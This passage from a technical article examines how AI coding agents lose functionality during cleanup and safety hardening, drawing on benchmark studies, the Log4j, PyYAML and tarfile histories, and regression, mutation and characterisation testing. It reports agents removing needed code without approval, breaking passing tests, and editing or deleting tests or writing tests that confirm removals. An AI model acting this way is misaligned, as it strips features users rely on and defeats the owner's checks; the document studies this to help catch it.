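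The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed every test in only 23% of the tasks. On average, it made 76.2% of the required deletions, by a measure similar to deletion recall. Removing nearly all the obsolete code did not guarantee success, since 12.4% of the failed runs across all seven models had removed at least 90% of it.

One agent deleted too little and another deleted too much. In a task from Jedi, a code-completion tool, the first agent, running DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state when it should have deleted it. To support that method, it added a second one for restoring the state. The other is the agent mentioned earlier that deleted a necessary interface and wrote a test confirming its absence. It ran on Kimi K3 and was working on explainshell, which explains shell commands.

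In 113 of the tasks, some test files were passing at the start. Agents made at least one of these files fail in 115 runs, about 15% of the runs on those tasks. In 72 of those 115 runs, they also fixed at least one failing test file, so progress on the task did not mean the rest of the program still worked.

The agents deleted much less of the code they were supposed to remove when the request didn't mention obsolete code. On a subset of 40 tasks, three models received a general request to get the software working again instead of an instruction to remove obsolete code. The share of required deletions that GPT-6.1 Sol made fell from 69.5% to 37.2%, and the other two models' shares fell by similar amounts. The models' scores for repairing failed tests without breaking others changed by about 6 points at most.

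### Control over removal, and guards that cause losses

A uniform preference for keeping or deleting code doesn't easily explain these results. The same model can leave obsolete code in one place and remove necessary code in another, and the balance between these errors varies with the model and the request. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that models are able to delete code but lack control over removal. Deciding where a removal should end requires knowing what else depends on the code, which a passing test often doesn't show.

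This also helps explain why language models avoid deleting code, even though the passing patches from older repair programs mostly deleted functionality. Those programs could change code in only a few ways, and deletion was often the one that passed. A language model can add a condition for the failing case and leave the rest of the code alone, so the easiest passing change may well be an addition.

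Agents' tendency to keep old code doesn't mean that requests for safer software rarely lead to lost functionality. A request such as "Make notekit safe to expose to the public" gives the agent a reason to remove things but doesn't name any code. If it has the same effect as *RepoClean*'s explicit cleanup instruction, it could lead to much more deletion than a request for a bug fix. Nobody appears to have tested this.

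An agent can also remove a capability without deleting any code. Suppose that, instead of deleting notekit's `run_macro`, the agent adds a guard:

```diff
 def run_macro(text):
+    if not text.startswith("date"):
+        raise PermissionError("macro blocked")
     return execute(parse(text))
```

The diff deletes no lines, so counting deleted lines would show no loss. But users can now run only macros that begin with "date", so a macro that adds up a column of expenses no longer works. A narrower guard could block only macros that touch files outside the user's notes, which would let the expenses macro run. To tell the two guards apart, someone has to try the macros that people use.

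## When is removing functionality for safety the right change?

Trying people's macros shows what a guard takes away from them, but not whether the added safety is worth the loss. Removing functionality is the right change when no narrower change would deal with the danger and someone with authority over the project accepts the loss. A reviewer can ask five questions about a proposed removal:

1. Is the danger inherent in the feature, or does it come from one way of using it?
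2. Would a narrower change remove the danger?
3. Who depends on the feature?
4. Did the request authorise the loss?
5. Is the removal declared, and can users reverse it?

An unfavourable answer doesn't always rule out a removal. During an attack, for example, a project may have to remove a feature before it knows who uses it, which makes it more important to be able to restore the feature quickly. The question about authority needs a strict reading, because an agent can describe almost any removal as a safety measure. A request to "stop loading pickle files" authorises the agent to remove that format from notekit, but "make notekit safe to expose to the public" doesn't, because the owner may have expected the agent to find a safe way to keep it.

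The Log4j, PyYAML and Python projects have each published records of how they handled a dangerous feature. Human developers made these decisions, so the records are examples of ways to remove functionality, not evidence of how AI agents behave.

### Log4j: removal during an attack

The Apache Software Foundation maintains Log4j, a library that Java programs use to write logs. Before December 2021, Log4j searched each logged message for expressions of the form `${...}` and replaced them with other information, a feature called message lookups. One type of lookup used JNDI, Java's system for finding objects by name, which could fetch an object from another server. If an attacker got a program to log a suitable expression, perhaps by typing it into a login form, Log4j could download the attacker's code and run it. On its *Security* page, Apache rates the severity of this flaw, CVE-2021-44228,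 at 10.0 out of 10.

Apache first tried a narrower fix. According to Apache's *Release notes* (2026), version 2.15.0 of 6 December 2021 turned message lookups off by default but left an option to turn them on. It also limited the addresses from which JNDI could fetch objects. Version 2.16.0, released on 13 December, removed message lookups and turned JNDI off by default. The next day, The Register's *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021) described the new version as a further attempt to stop attackers from exploiting the flaw.

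The two features needed different treatment. Logged text often comes from strangers, so acting on expressions inside it is inherently dangerous, and few people seemed likely to miss message lookups. Apache's developers had searched GitHub and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and found no sign that anyone used them. JNDI has legitimate uses in Log4j, such as sending log entries to a message queue, so Apache kept it behind a setting called `log4j2.enableJndi`. Apache's *LOG4J2-3208*, the issue that proposed this change, says the large majority of users are unlikely to need JNDI. The evidence for both judgements was weak, since a search of public websites can't find private code and the issue gives no figures.

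Apache told users what it had removed, why, and how to turn JNDI back on. It also said the removal was recommended but not necessary to fix the original flaw. In a separate issue, *Remove support for Lookups in messages*, Apache asked for Log4j to log a message whenever a configuration still used one of the old options, so administrators could learn of the removal from their own logs. Lookups in configuration files, which administrators write themselves, continued to work. Apache recommended that people who needed the message-queue feature use version 2.12.2 instead of turning JNDI on in 2.16.0.

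The announcement also mistakenly told users that they could restore message lookups with the option `%msg{lookup}`, although the same release had removed them.

The removal later proved more important than it had seemed. The fix in 2.15.0 was incomplete for some configurations, and Apache at first said the remaining flaw could make a program stop working. Bitnami's *Security Notices* report that the flaw's severity score later rose from 3.7 to 9.0, and Apache now says it can let attackers run code remotely. Users who had installed 2.16.0 were already protected. Four days after 2.16.0, version 2.17.0 replaced the single JNDI setting with three, so that a program could turn on one use of JNDI without the others.

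### PyYAML: an explicit choice

PyYAML is a Python library that reads YAML, a text format that many programs use for settings. A YAML file can also describe Python objects. Tenable's *CVE-2017-18342* explains that before version 5.1, the ordinary call `yaml.load(input)` could run arbitrary code if the file came from an untrusted source. The danger depends on where a program's files come from, which its programmers can know but PyYAML can't detect. One program may read files from strangers, while another reads only files that it wrote itself and needs the Python objects in them.

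Version 5.1 therefore kept unsafe loading under an explicit name, `UnsafeLoader`, and displayed a warning if a program called `load` without choosing a loader. The April 2019 report *yaml.load(input) deprecated* (qlquanle, 2019) quotes the warning: "calling yaml.load() without Loader=... is deprecated, as the default Loader is unsafe". PyYAML's page about the warning explained how to choose a loader and asked people who saw the warning in somebody else's software to notify that software's authors, since users often can't change the code that causes the problem.

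About two and a half years later, in October 2021, Ingy dot Net (2021) announced in *PyYAML-6.0 Released* that programmers now had to specify a loader. A call without one fails with an error, even if the file is harmless, but adding one argument fixes it.

In the meantime, `load` had used `FullLoader`, a compromise meant to be safe without giving up much functionality. After people found new ways to attack it in July 2020, PyYAML advised users to avoid it for the time being. Once users had to choose a loader themselves, the project no longer had to find one default that suited everyone.

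### tarfile: a safer default after notice

Python's `tarfile` module extracts tar archives, which bundle many files into one. The format can record details such as file ownership, permissions and links to other files. A malicious archive can exploit these features to write outside the folder the user chose. Python's documentation already warned users to inspect untrusted archives, but in *PEP 706*, a formal proposal to change Python, Viktorin (2023) argues that such warnings are not enough. Inspecting an archive correctly is difficult, and the call that extracts it looks harmless in a code review.

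Simply removing the risky features would have harmed people who restore backups, because a backup should preserve links and permissions. Viktorin instead proposed three filters that control what `tarfile` extracts:

- `fully_trusted` keeps the old behaviour.
- `tar` blocks writes outside the chosen folder but keeps most features of the format.
- `data` also refuses dangerous links and device files, and it ignores ownership.

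The Python Steering Council accepted the plan. Python 3.12 and 3.13 kept the old behaviour but displayed a warning if a program didn't choose a filter. Two releases is the shortest warning period that Python's policy allows. Python 3.14 made `data` the default, and a program can still get the old behaviour with `filter='fully_trusted'`. In April 2023, Viktorin also added the filters to Python 3.11 without the warning or the new default, which let users of that version adopt the safer behaviour without affecting anyone else's programs.

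Viktorin wanted users to notice when `tarfile` refuses to extract a file. By default, `tarfile` ignores some kinds of error, so the proposal put refusals in a category that stops the extraction. But the `data` filter drops ownership information without raising an error. In Python 3.14, an administrator who missed the warnings and restores a backup without choosing a filter may therefore get every file back with the wrong owner.

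The new default also didn't remove the danger entirely. Tenable's *CVE-2025-4517* describes a flaw that let an archive write outside the chosen folder even with the `data` filter on. A project that removes functionality for safety should test that the change makes the code safer.

PyYAML's approach interrupts every program whose developer hasn't made a choice, so nobody can overlook the change. Python's approach doesn't interrupt most programs, but people who relied on the old behaviour may discover the change late. Requiring a choice is better if a silent change could do serious damage and the choice is easy to make, while a safer default makes more sense if most developers would choose it anyway.

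### How to declare a removal

Suppose that notekit's test suite includes a test that loads a pickle file. Change B, which drops the pickle option from `load`, makes that test fail. The agent shouldn't respond by deleting the test. It should write a declaration such as this one in the pull request:

```text
Removed: load() no longer reads pickle files.
Reason: A malicious pickle file can run code on the server.
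Approval needed from: notekit's owner.
Migration: Run convert_pickle on trusted files to save them as JSON.
Tests: Replace test_load_pickle with test_load_refuses_pickle.
```

The first line names what users can no longer do, which "Hardened input handling" does not. The reason should also explain why a narrower change wouldn't be enough. The approval has to come from a person with authority over the feature, so the agent can't supply it. The migration path lets users keep doing their work, in this case through a separate command that converts old notes to JSON. That command has to load pickle files, so the owner should run it only on trusted files and keep it out of the public service.

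The new test checks that the dangerous behaviour is gone:

```python
def test_load_refuses_pickle():
    path, marker = make_malicious_pickle()
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        load(path, "pickle")
    assert not marker.exists()
```

The invented helper `make_malicious_pickle` writes a pickle file containing code that creates a second file, the marker. The test passes only if `load` reports an error and the marker doesn't appear. Checking for the error alone isn't enough, because `load` could run the malicious code before reporting it. Since agents tend to guard code that they should delete, the test should attempt the attack instead of checking that some lines are missing.

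If the owner approves, the agent replaces the old test with the new one, and the pull request records who approved the change and why. A feature inventory can also record the approval. If the owner refuses, the old test stays and the agent has to restore the pickle option.

When a project turns a feature off instead of deleting it, the old tests are still useful. The commit that disabled JNDI (Goers, 2021, *File disable-jndi-by-default.patch of Package log4j.22206*) added a new test, `JndiDisabledLookupTest`. It also edited the existing JNDI tests, mostly by adding lines, presumably to turn JNDI on before the old checks ran. A project can then test that the feature is off by default and still works for people who turn it on.

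An undeclared change can make software less safe. Log4j 2.21.0 renamed a setting that prevented attackers from forging extra lines in a log, and its documentation didn't mention the new name. Some users who kept the old name lost the protection without warning. Apache restored support for the old name in version 2.25.4, released in March 2026.

### Should an agent remove first or ask first?

One view is that an agent that finds a serious hazard should remove the feature immediately and report the removal afterwards. An attacker won't wait for a discussion, and a project can restore a feature more easily than it can recover stolen data. People may also underestimate the danger, as they did with the flaw that remained in Log4j 2.15.0. This view is strongest when attackers can already reach the flaw, nobody with authority is available, and users can easily notice and reverse the removal.

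The opposing view is that the agent should propose the removal and wait for approval. Code rarely shows who relies on a feature. Log4j's developers could only estimate this, even though they knew their users much better than an agent would. They also had the authority to decide, which an agent lacks unless someone grants it. Waiting is the better choice when the software isn't yet exposed, when the change would be hard to undo, or when the agent doesn't know who would be affected.

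Asking other developers first can also be quick. On the day Log4j 2.16.0 was released, a developer of Quarkus, a framework for Java programs, prepared a change to disable JNDI there too. Douglas (2021) explained in *Disabling JNDI by default* that most Quarkus programs probably didn't need JNDI, but he wanted to hear what others thought. The first reply came within five minutes and supported the idea. One reply is little evidence of what users need, but the message gave other developers a chance to object.

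Some automated tools encourage people to skip this step. Pixee's documentation describes a tool that adds PyYAML's `SafeLoader` to calls that don't specify a loader. It labels the change "Merge Without Review" and calls the safe loader a drop-in replacement for most uses. But the change would break a program that needs to load Python objects from its own files, and a reviewer might know of one. The argument for acting first is also weaker than it was for Log4j, because the tool applies the change whether or not an attack is under way.

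An agent that works through pull requests can often satisfy both sides by writing the removal at once, marking it as urgent and leaving a person to merge it. The dispute is harder to avoid when an agent can change running software by itself. In an emergency, such an agent should disable the feature rather than delete it, ensure that any attempt to use it produces a clear error, and notify the owner immediately.

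### The verdicts on notekit

The owner wanted to make notekit safe before exposing it to the public, so no attack was under way and the agent had time to ask questions.

**Change B**, which drops the pickle option, is defensible if the agent declares it. The ability to run code is part of how pickle works, and JSON can store notes without that ability. A restricted loader would also be reasonable because it would keep old files readable. But the change the agent delivered is a capability loss, because the summary doesn't mention pickle, nobody approved the removal, and users have no way to convert their files. The error message, "unknown format", also gives no indication that notekit used to accept these files.

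Whether **Change A**, which deletes `run_macro`, is right depends on what macros can do and who will write notes. If macros can only insert dates and add numbers, exposing notekit to the public is no reason to delete them. If macros can run any Python code and strangers can submit notes, leaving the feature unchanged would let those strangers control the server. In that case, the agent could limit the available commands or allow macros only in the owner's notes. It could find out what macros do by reading the code, but it would have to ask the owner about who will write notes.

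**Change C** stops `fetch` from following redirects by default. Whether that is right also depends on who chooses the addresses `fetch` opens and which private services the server can reach, and the agent should have asked about both. A malicious web page could redirect notekit to a service on the owner's private network that strangers can't normally reach. But if strangers can choose the address, they can enter the private one directly, and Change C wouldn't stop them. Checking every address, including the destination of each redirect, would give better protection and let ordinary redirects work. Callers can reverse the change with `follow_redirects=True`, but only if they know the default has changed.

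**Change D**, which makes `share` send a note to only the first 10 recipients, is a capability loss because it fails silently. If the owner wants a limit to prevent spam, `share` should reject a longer list with an error before it sends anything. The new limit would hardly slow down a spammer, who could call `share` again with the next 10 addresses. But a user who shares a note with 25 colleagues could easily miss that 15 of them never received it.

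## What do existing regression tests catch?

Existing regression tests catch a loss of functionality only if one of them runs the affected code and checks the result that changed. Of the agent's four code changes to notekit, the original suite catches only Change D, which makes `share` return 10 receipts instead of 25. It misses the removal of the macros and the pickle option, and the new default in `fetch` (Changes A, B and C).

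### Running the old tests on the new code

A regression run combines the agent's version of the code with the tests from the version the agent started from. Suppose that the labels `before` and `after` mark those two versions of notekit in Git, the program that stores the project's history:

```bash
git switch --detach before
pytest -rA > before.txt
git switch --detach after
git checkout before -- test_notekit.py
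pytest -rA > after.txt
```

The first two commands run the old tests on the old code and save each test's result. The next two switch to the agent's version and put the old test file back, which undoes Change E. The last command runs the old tests on the new code. In a larger project, the owner would also have to restore any helper files and settings that control which tests run.

The owner can then compare the two results for each test:

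| Old code | New code | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The behaviour that the test checks survived |
| Pass | Fail | The agent broke that behaviour or changed it on purpose |
| Fail | Pass | The agent fixed something |
| Fail | Fail | The test gives no evidence about the change |

Comparing the total number of passing tests before and after a change can miss regressions. If 195 of 200 tests pass both times, the agent may have fixed five tests and broken five others. A test that no longer runs should count as a failure, because deleting a function can stop a whole test file from loading. Some tests also fail at random, for example when a network is slow, so it's worth repeating a run before concluding that the agent broke something.

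*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to grade agents on reorganising code without changing its behaviour. It runs the project's tests before and after the agent's change, and the agent fails if any relevant test goes from passing to failing. It also checks that the agent hasn't modified any test files.

### Why the agent's copy of the tests is not enough

An agent that edits a test controls both the result and the standard for judging it. If notekit's agent had limited `share` to 3 recipients instead of 10, it could have set the test's limit to 3 as well, and the test would still have passed.

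Agents often change test files. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Many of those edits are useful, but agents also delete tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* found that agents deleted 82 tests and added 31 in Java pull requests where their test changes didn't increase coverage and existing tests didn't already run every changed line. Some of the deleted tests may have been obsolete, but the only way to find out whether the new code would have failed them is to run the old suite.

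New tests can also treat lost functionality as correct behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) studied this by adding small faults that the existing tests missed to code from 145 pull requests to three Python projects. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the new tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and exposed the fault. In one case from SciPy, a scientific computing library, the fault made a function raise an error when called with its default settings, and the new test required that error. An agent that removes a feature and then writes tests from its own code could make the same mistake.

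### How much of a change do existing tests run?

The coverage rates given earlier (61.5% of changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python) combine pull requests whose coverage tends to be close to either 0% or 100%. Existing tests ran 71.1% of the changed lines in the median Java pull request and none in the median Python one.

Part of the Python result is explained by the fact that old tests can't be expected to run new features. Among Python pull requests that also changed tests, existing tests ran an average of 18.3% of the changed lines for new features and 36.4% for bug fixes. But they ran only 42.9% when agents were reorganising code, which shouldn't alter its behaviour, though that figure comes from just 44 pull requests.

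Coverage was especially poor for lines that raise an error, which is how a program usually rejects input. Of the error-raising lines that agents added, 82.3% in Python and 67.5% in Java were never run by any test, old or new. If no test runs such a line, no test supplies the input it rejects, so the suite would pass even if the program used to accept that input.

As mentioned earlier, these figures cover only added lines. For those lines, *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* calculates:

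diff coverage = lines that tests ran / (lines that tests ran + lines that tests did not run)

Diff coverage can be misleading, as Notekit shows. The agent's diff adds two lines to `notekit.py`, a new `def` line for `fetch` and a new `return` line in `share`. Python runs the `def` line when it loads the file, and the sharing test runs the `return` line. Diff coverage is therefore 100% (2/2), even though the original suite misses three of the four code changes. For a change that only deletes code, diff coverage is undefined (0/0).

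The owner can check whether the tests ran the lines the agent deleted by measuring coverage on the old code. For notekit, this would show that no test ran the body of `run_macro` or the line that loads a pickle file. It wouldn't reveal the problem with Change C, because the old first line of `fetch` also ran when Python loaded the file containing it.

### Would any test fail if a function disappeared?

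Extreme mutation testing directly measures whether a test suite would detect the removal of a function's code. A tool empties the body of one function, runs the tests and checks whether any fail. It then restores the function and moves on to the next. A function is pseudo-tested if the tests run it but none fail when its body is removed.

*Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a small calculator whose total starts at 0. The only test adds 6 and checks that the total is even. The test runs every line of the calculator, so coverage is 100%. But if someone empties the `add` function, the total stays at 0, which is also even, and the test still passes.

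If a function returns a value, the tool replaces its body with code that returns a fixed value. If the function returns a number, the tool tries 0 and then 1, and classifies the function as pseudo-tested only if every test passes both times.

Niedermayr and colleagues applied this method to 14 open-source Java projects. In the six projects with unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, an average of 11.41% of the functions that the tests ran were pseudo-tested. The average was 35.48% in the eight projects where they used system tests, which run much of the program at once and check the end result. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018), Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues repeated the experiment on 21 Java projects with a tool called Descartes. They classed 2,540 of 28,808 functions (9%) as pseudo-tested, with rates from 1% to 46% across projects.

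These rates exclude functions that no test runs, which an agent could also remove unnoticed. Niedermayr and colleagues therefore combine the two measures:

share of functions effectively tested = share that tests run × (1 − pseudo-tested share)

In Histone, one of the projects studied, tests ran 73.0% of the functions, but 24.8% of those were pseudo-tested, meaning that no test failed when the function's body was removed. The tests therefore caught the removal of about 55% of all functions (0.730 × 0.752). This is an upper limit on how much of the code the tests protect, because a test that fails when a whole function is removed may still miss smaller damage.

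The same calculation works for notekit. Suppose that the test with 25 people is the only test of `share`, and consider five functions, including `send`, which `share` uses to deliver each note:

| Function emptied | Do the old tests run it? | Does a test fail? |
|---|---|---|
| `share` | Yes | Yes, because there are no receipts |
| `send` | Yes | No, because `share` still returns a list of 25 items |
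| `load` | Yes | Yes, because there is no note |
| `fetch` | No | No |
| `run_macro` | No | No |

The test counts the receipts but doesn't check their contents. If the body of `send` is removed, `share` returns 25 empty values and the test still passes, although nobody receives the note. The tests run three of the five functions, but one of those three is pseudo-tested, so only two of the five (40%) are effectively tested.

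Vera-Pérez and colleagues found similar gaps in widely used software. One test in Apache Commons IO, a Java library, checked a function that writes the same data to two places. The test only compared the two copies, so it passed even when the function wrote nothing. In Sat4j, a program for solving logic problems, 68 tests ran a function that speeds up the search. None failed without it, because the program still found the same answers. Users would have had a slower program, which can also be a loss of capability.

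Some pseudo-tested functions don't need better tests. Vera-Pérez and colleagues showed 101 of them to the lead developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth the effort of testing better. The developers often dismissed functions that were very simple or only produced debugging messages. They also dismissed some because few people used the feature, but an agent looking for risky code to remove might choose such a feature. The owner should reconsider functions dismissed for that reason before asking an agent to make the software safer.

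Deleting `run_macro` and running the old tests is already an extreme mutation test of that function, but the owner can't tell from a pass whether anyone needed it. If the owner runs the mutation tool before the agent starts, the results show which functions need tests first. The owner can then use the coverage report to add functions that no test runs to that list.

### Losses inside a function

Emptying whole functions is too crude to detect some gaps. An empty `load` fails the JSON test, so `load` doesn't count as pseudo-tested, even though no test checks its pickle option. Ordinary mutation testing changes individual instructions, for example by replacing "greater than" with "less than". It can find smaller gaps, but it takes many more test runs because there are many more instructions than functions. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) describes this trade-off.

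Charoosaei and colleagues used ordinary mutation to create the faults in their study. Existing tests caught 58.6% of the faults in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit (a library for quantum computing) and 16.0% in pandas (a library for data analysis). Some of the remaining faults may not have changed the program's behavior, so the researchers had a language model try to write a test that distinguished each faulty version from the correct one. It succeeded for 17% of all the tested faults in SciPy, 19% in Qiskit and 61% in pandas, so at least that many were real faults that the existing tests missed. The share of missed faults is probably lower across the projects as a whole, because the study left out pull requests whose changes the existing tests fully covered.

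### Checking tests that agents write

Raghavendra and colleagues use extreme mutation to judge tests written by agents. In each of 90 tasks, an agent writes tests for a particular part of a program. The tests must pass on the working code and fail when the researchers replace the relevant code with a stub that does nothing.

In one task, the agent had to test how paperless-ngx, a program for managing documents, processes incoming email. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, chose a case in which both messages had already been read, so there was nothing to do. Its test checked that the function returned zero, made no changes and left both messages in place. A function that does nothing would pass all three checks. A better test would have the function delete some messages and then check that they were gone.

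Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found this pattern in the top models' failures. The agents wrote tests that ran a lot of code but checked too little of what it did. No one appears to have made a comparable measurement of how many functions are pseudo-tested in agent-written software.

### Telling an agent which tests to run

A good test suite helps an agent avoid mistakes only if the agent runs the relevant tests before it submits its change. Running the full suite can take too long, but running only the tests for the edited file may miss damage to other parts of the program. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a tool that shows the agent which tests its edit could affect.

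TDAD examines the code without running it and records which functions call each other, which files use each other and which tests seem to belong to which code, partly by matching names such as `test_foo.py` and `foo.py`. It saves these links in a text file. After editing the code, the agent looks up the related tests in that file, runs them and tries to fix any failures.

Alonso and colleagues tested TDAD on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real Python issues. They used a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder small enough to run on consumer hardware. One group of runs had no extra help, another had instructions to write tests before code, and a third had those instructions plus TDAD's list of tests.

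| Result | No extra help | Test-first instructions | Instructions and TDAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Previously passing tests that failed | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 (30.2%) | 25 (33.3%) | 25 (33.3%) |

With TDAD, the share of tests that broke fell by 70%, and the agent solved two fewer tasks. But its patches were no less likely to break something. The share fell because fewer patches were very damaging, and two tasks account for almost all of the drop. In one, the agent broke 322 tests without TDAD and 12 with it. In the other, it broke 80 tests without TDAD and produced no patch with it. Excluding those two tasks, the share of tests that broke was nearly the same, at 1.8% without TDAD and 1.7% with it.

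The result for test-first instructions is similarly fragile, because four tasks account for 683 of the 799 failures. Alonso and colleagues suggest that long instructions left the small model less room for information about the project, which might not be a problem for a larger model.

They also suggest that the agent with TDAD produced fewer patches because it held back when the list showed a high risk. But the agent with only test-first instructions produced almost as few, so the instructions may be the cause.

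In a smaller trial with a different model and agent, TDAD raised the number of solved tasks from six to eight out of 25. No patch broke a test with or without the tool, so the trial doesn't show whether TDAD prevents regressions. Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests and studied only Python projects. TDAD can also miss links that exist only while the program is running, such as when a user's input determines which function the program calls.

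Even a perfect list can include only tests that exist. For notekit, TDAD could direct the agent to the sharing test, which would reveal Change D if the agent did not edit the test. TDAD could not suggest tests for macros, web pages or pickle files because none exist. Someone would first have to write tests that record what those features do now.

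## How do characterisation tests record what the code does now?

Whoever writes a characterisation test doesn't need to know what the code is supposed to do, because the expected result comes from running the existing code. The programmer Michael Feathers coined the term, and his book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* gives a recipe, which alvarogarcia7 (2016) quotes in *quote characterization tests*. In outline:

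1. Call a piece of the code from a test.
2. Write an assertion, a line that checks the result, that you know will fail.
3. Read the actual result in the failure message.
4. Change the assertion so that it expects that result.
5. Repeat.

Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, names each new test `x` because he doesn't yet know what it will show. The owner could start testing notekit's `share` function like this. The invented `outbox` is a list that stands in for the mail server, so the test doesn't send anything to real people.

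```python
def test_x(outbox):
    assert share("Minutes", ["ana", "ben", "ana"]) is None
```

The test fails because `share` returns receipts, and the failure message shows them:

```text
assert ['sent to ana', 'sent to ben', 'sent to ana'] is None
```

The owner copies the receipts into the test, records the contents of the outbox in the same way and chooses a better name:

```python
def test_share_currently_sends_twice_to_a_repeated_name(outbox):
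    receipts = share("Minutes", ["ana", "ben", "ana"])
    assert receipts == ["sent to ana", "sent to ben", "sent to ana"]
    assert outbox == ["ana", "ben", "ana"]
```

Unlike notekit's original test, this one fails if `send` does nothing. It also shows that Ana gets two copies of the note. That may be a bug, and the word "currently" in the test's name indicates that the owner hasn't decided whether it is.

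According to an article on the ploeh blog, the first assertion has to fail because programmers often write checks that can never fail. Changing the assertion in step 4 could reintroduce that mistake. The article therefore describes a variant in which the programmer writes the expected result, deliberately breaks the code to see each assertion fail, and then restores it. For the test above, the owner could stop `send` from adding names to the outbox and confirm that the last line fails.

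### Why the tests must come before the change

The owner should write, run and commit these tests before the agent edits any code. A test written from the agent's version of `share` would record that 25 recipients produce 10 receipts, and it would pass. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls this the "Regression Only Trap", in which a test that has to pass on the current version can't catch a bug introduced in that version.

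Committing the tests gives the owner a copy to restore if the agent edits them later. In the Git commands shown earlier, the owner would put the label `before` on the commit that contains the new tests, and would restore the new test files along with the old one. A coding agent can write the tests, as long as the owner commits them before asking it to make notekit safer.

### Choosing what to record

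The test with Ana and Ben would miss Change D, because the new limit affects only lists of more than 10 people. The owner needs inputs that trigger the behaviour users depend on, and can find them in several places.

Test inputs can come from examples in the documentation, which cover the documented uses, and from logs, which also include uses that nobody documented. A month of logs will miss a feature that people use once a year. The owner should replace any private data before saving a logged request as a test. A coverage report on the old code shows which lines the chosen inputs haven't reached.

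A tutorial from freeCodeCamp recommends also testing edge cases, such as empty and missing values, duplicates, and values on either side of a threshold. In one of its examples, a function gives no discount on an order of 5,000 but 10% on an order of 5,001. The tutorial records both results, even though the first looks like a mistake.

A language model can suggest inputs, but the expected results should come from running the code. The tutorial gives the example of a function that discounts prices for customers over 65. A model might write a test that expects the discount at exactly 65, because that is a common rule, even though the function gives no discount at that age.

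Tests that record only return values can miss lost behaviour. In another of the tutorial's examples, cancelling an order also releases the reserved stock and writes an entry in an audit log. A new version could drop both steps and still return the same order. But if the tests recorded every internal step, a harmless reorganisation of the code would fail them. The tutorial's rule of thumb is to record a behaviour if somebody outside the function could notice a change in it.

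### Times, random values and network calls

A record is useful only if unchanged code gives the same result every time. If a notekit macro inserts today's date, a test that expects that date will fail tomorrow. The owner can set the clock to a fixed time during the test and start the random number generator from a fixed seed so that it produces the same sequence on each run. Where that isn't possible, the test can check only part of the result. For example, the tutorial's test checks only that an activation time is present, so it would pass even if the time were wrong.

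For network calls, a test usually replaces the remote service with a stand-in that returns a fixed reply. The test can then check the request, such as the amount and currency that a program sends to a payment company. But a stand-in can also hide behaviour that the test needs to check. If the owner replaces the whole web request inside `fetch` with a saved page, no redirect happens during the test, so it can't detect Change C. A small web server on the test machine, with one address that redirects to another, would let the test run the real request code.

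Sometimes a program has to change before a test can control it, for example so that the test can supply its own database. Feathers considers this the hardest part of the method. The tutorial advises keeping such changes mechanical and leaving the program's logic alone, because no tests protect the code yet.

### Snapshots, side-by-side runs and general properties

When a result is too long to paste into a test, the test can save it to a file and compare later results with it. Programmers call this snapshot, golden-master or approval testing, and Learn Agile Practices' *Characterization Tests for Legacy code* lists all three as names for characterisation tests. The method suits output such as web pages and reports. But a new page header can make hundreds of results differ from their saved files at once. Snapshot tools usually have a command that accepts every new result, and anyone who runs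 it without reading the differences could accept a missing table along with the new header.

If the old version still runs, the owner doesn't need to save its results. Differential testing gives the same inputs to the old and new versions and compares what they do. A program called a fuzzer can generate the inputs, so the comparison can cover thousands of cases that nobody thought of.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used this method to check code that language models had rewritten. They took 364 short Python programs and functions and asked six models to make each one faster and, separately, to make it simpler. They told each model to return the original code if it couldn't improve it safely. They then ran each rewrite and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs, and counted the rewrite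 as different if any output differed.

Of the 3,538 rewrites that ran properly, 933 (26%) behaved differently from the original. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. The programs' own tests missed 202 of those 933 (22%). More tests didn't necessarily help. One collection averaged 21 tests per program and another had three, but both missed about the same share. The models are old by now and each had a single attempt, so the 26% is a poor guide to current coding agents. The 22% depends on the tests as well as the models, and tests in real projects may be better or worse.

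Differential testing works best on functions that take data and return a result. For `share`, each version would need its own outbox, or both would send the note to the same people.

Property-based testing also generates many inputs but doesn't need the old version. The owner states a rule that should hold for all of them. For `share`, one such rule is that every recipient produces a receipt:

```python
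@given(lists(text(), max_size=100))
def test_one_receipt_per_recipient(people):
    assert len(share("Minutes", people)) == len(people)
```

Hypothesis, a Python library, runs this test on many different lists. After Change D, the test fails on any list of more than 10 names, and Hypothesis then searches for the shortest failing list, which has 11 names. The method suits behaviour that follows a simple rule, such as getting the same note back after saving and loading it. It checks only what the rule covers, so this test would pass even if every receipt were blank.

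### Recording behaviour before a large refactoring

These tests suit refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (Smolić, Brčić and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which language models wrote the tests and then refactored the code. The software was the visible part of a commercial web application, with about 19,000 lines of code and no consistent tests.

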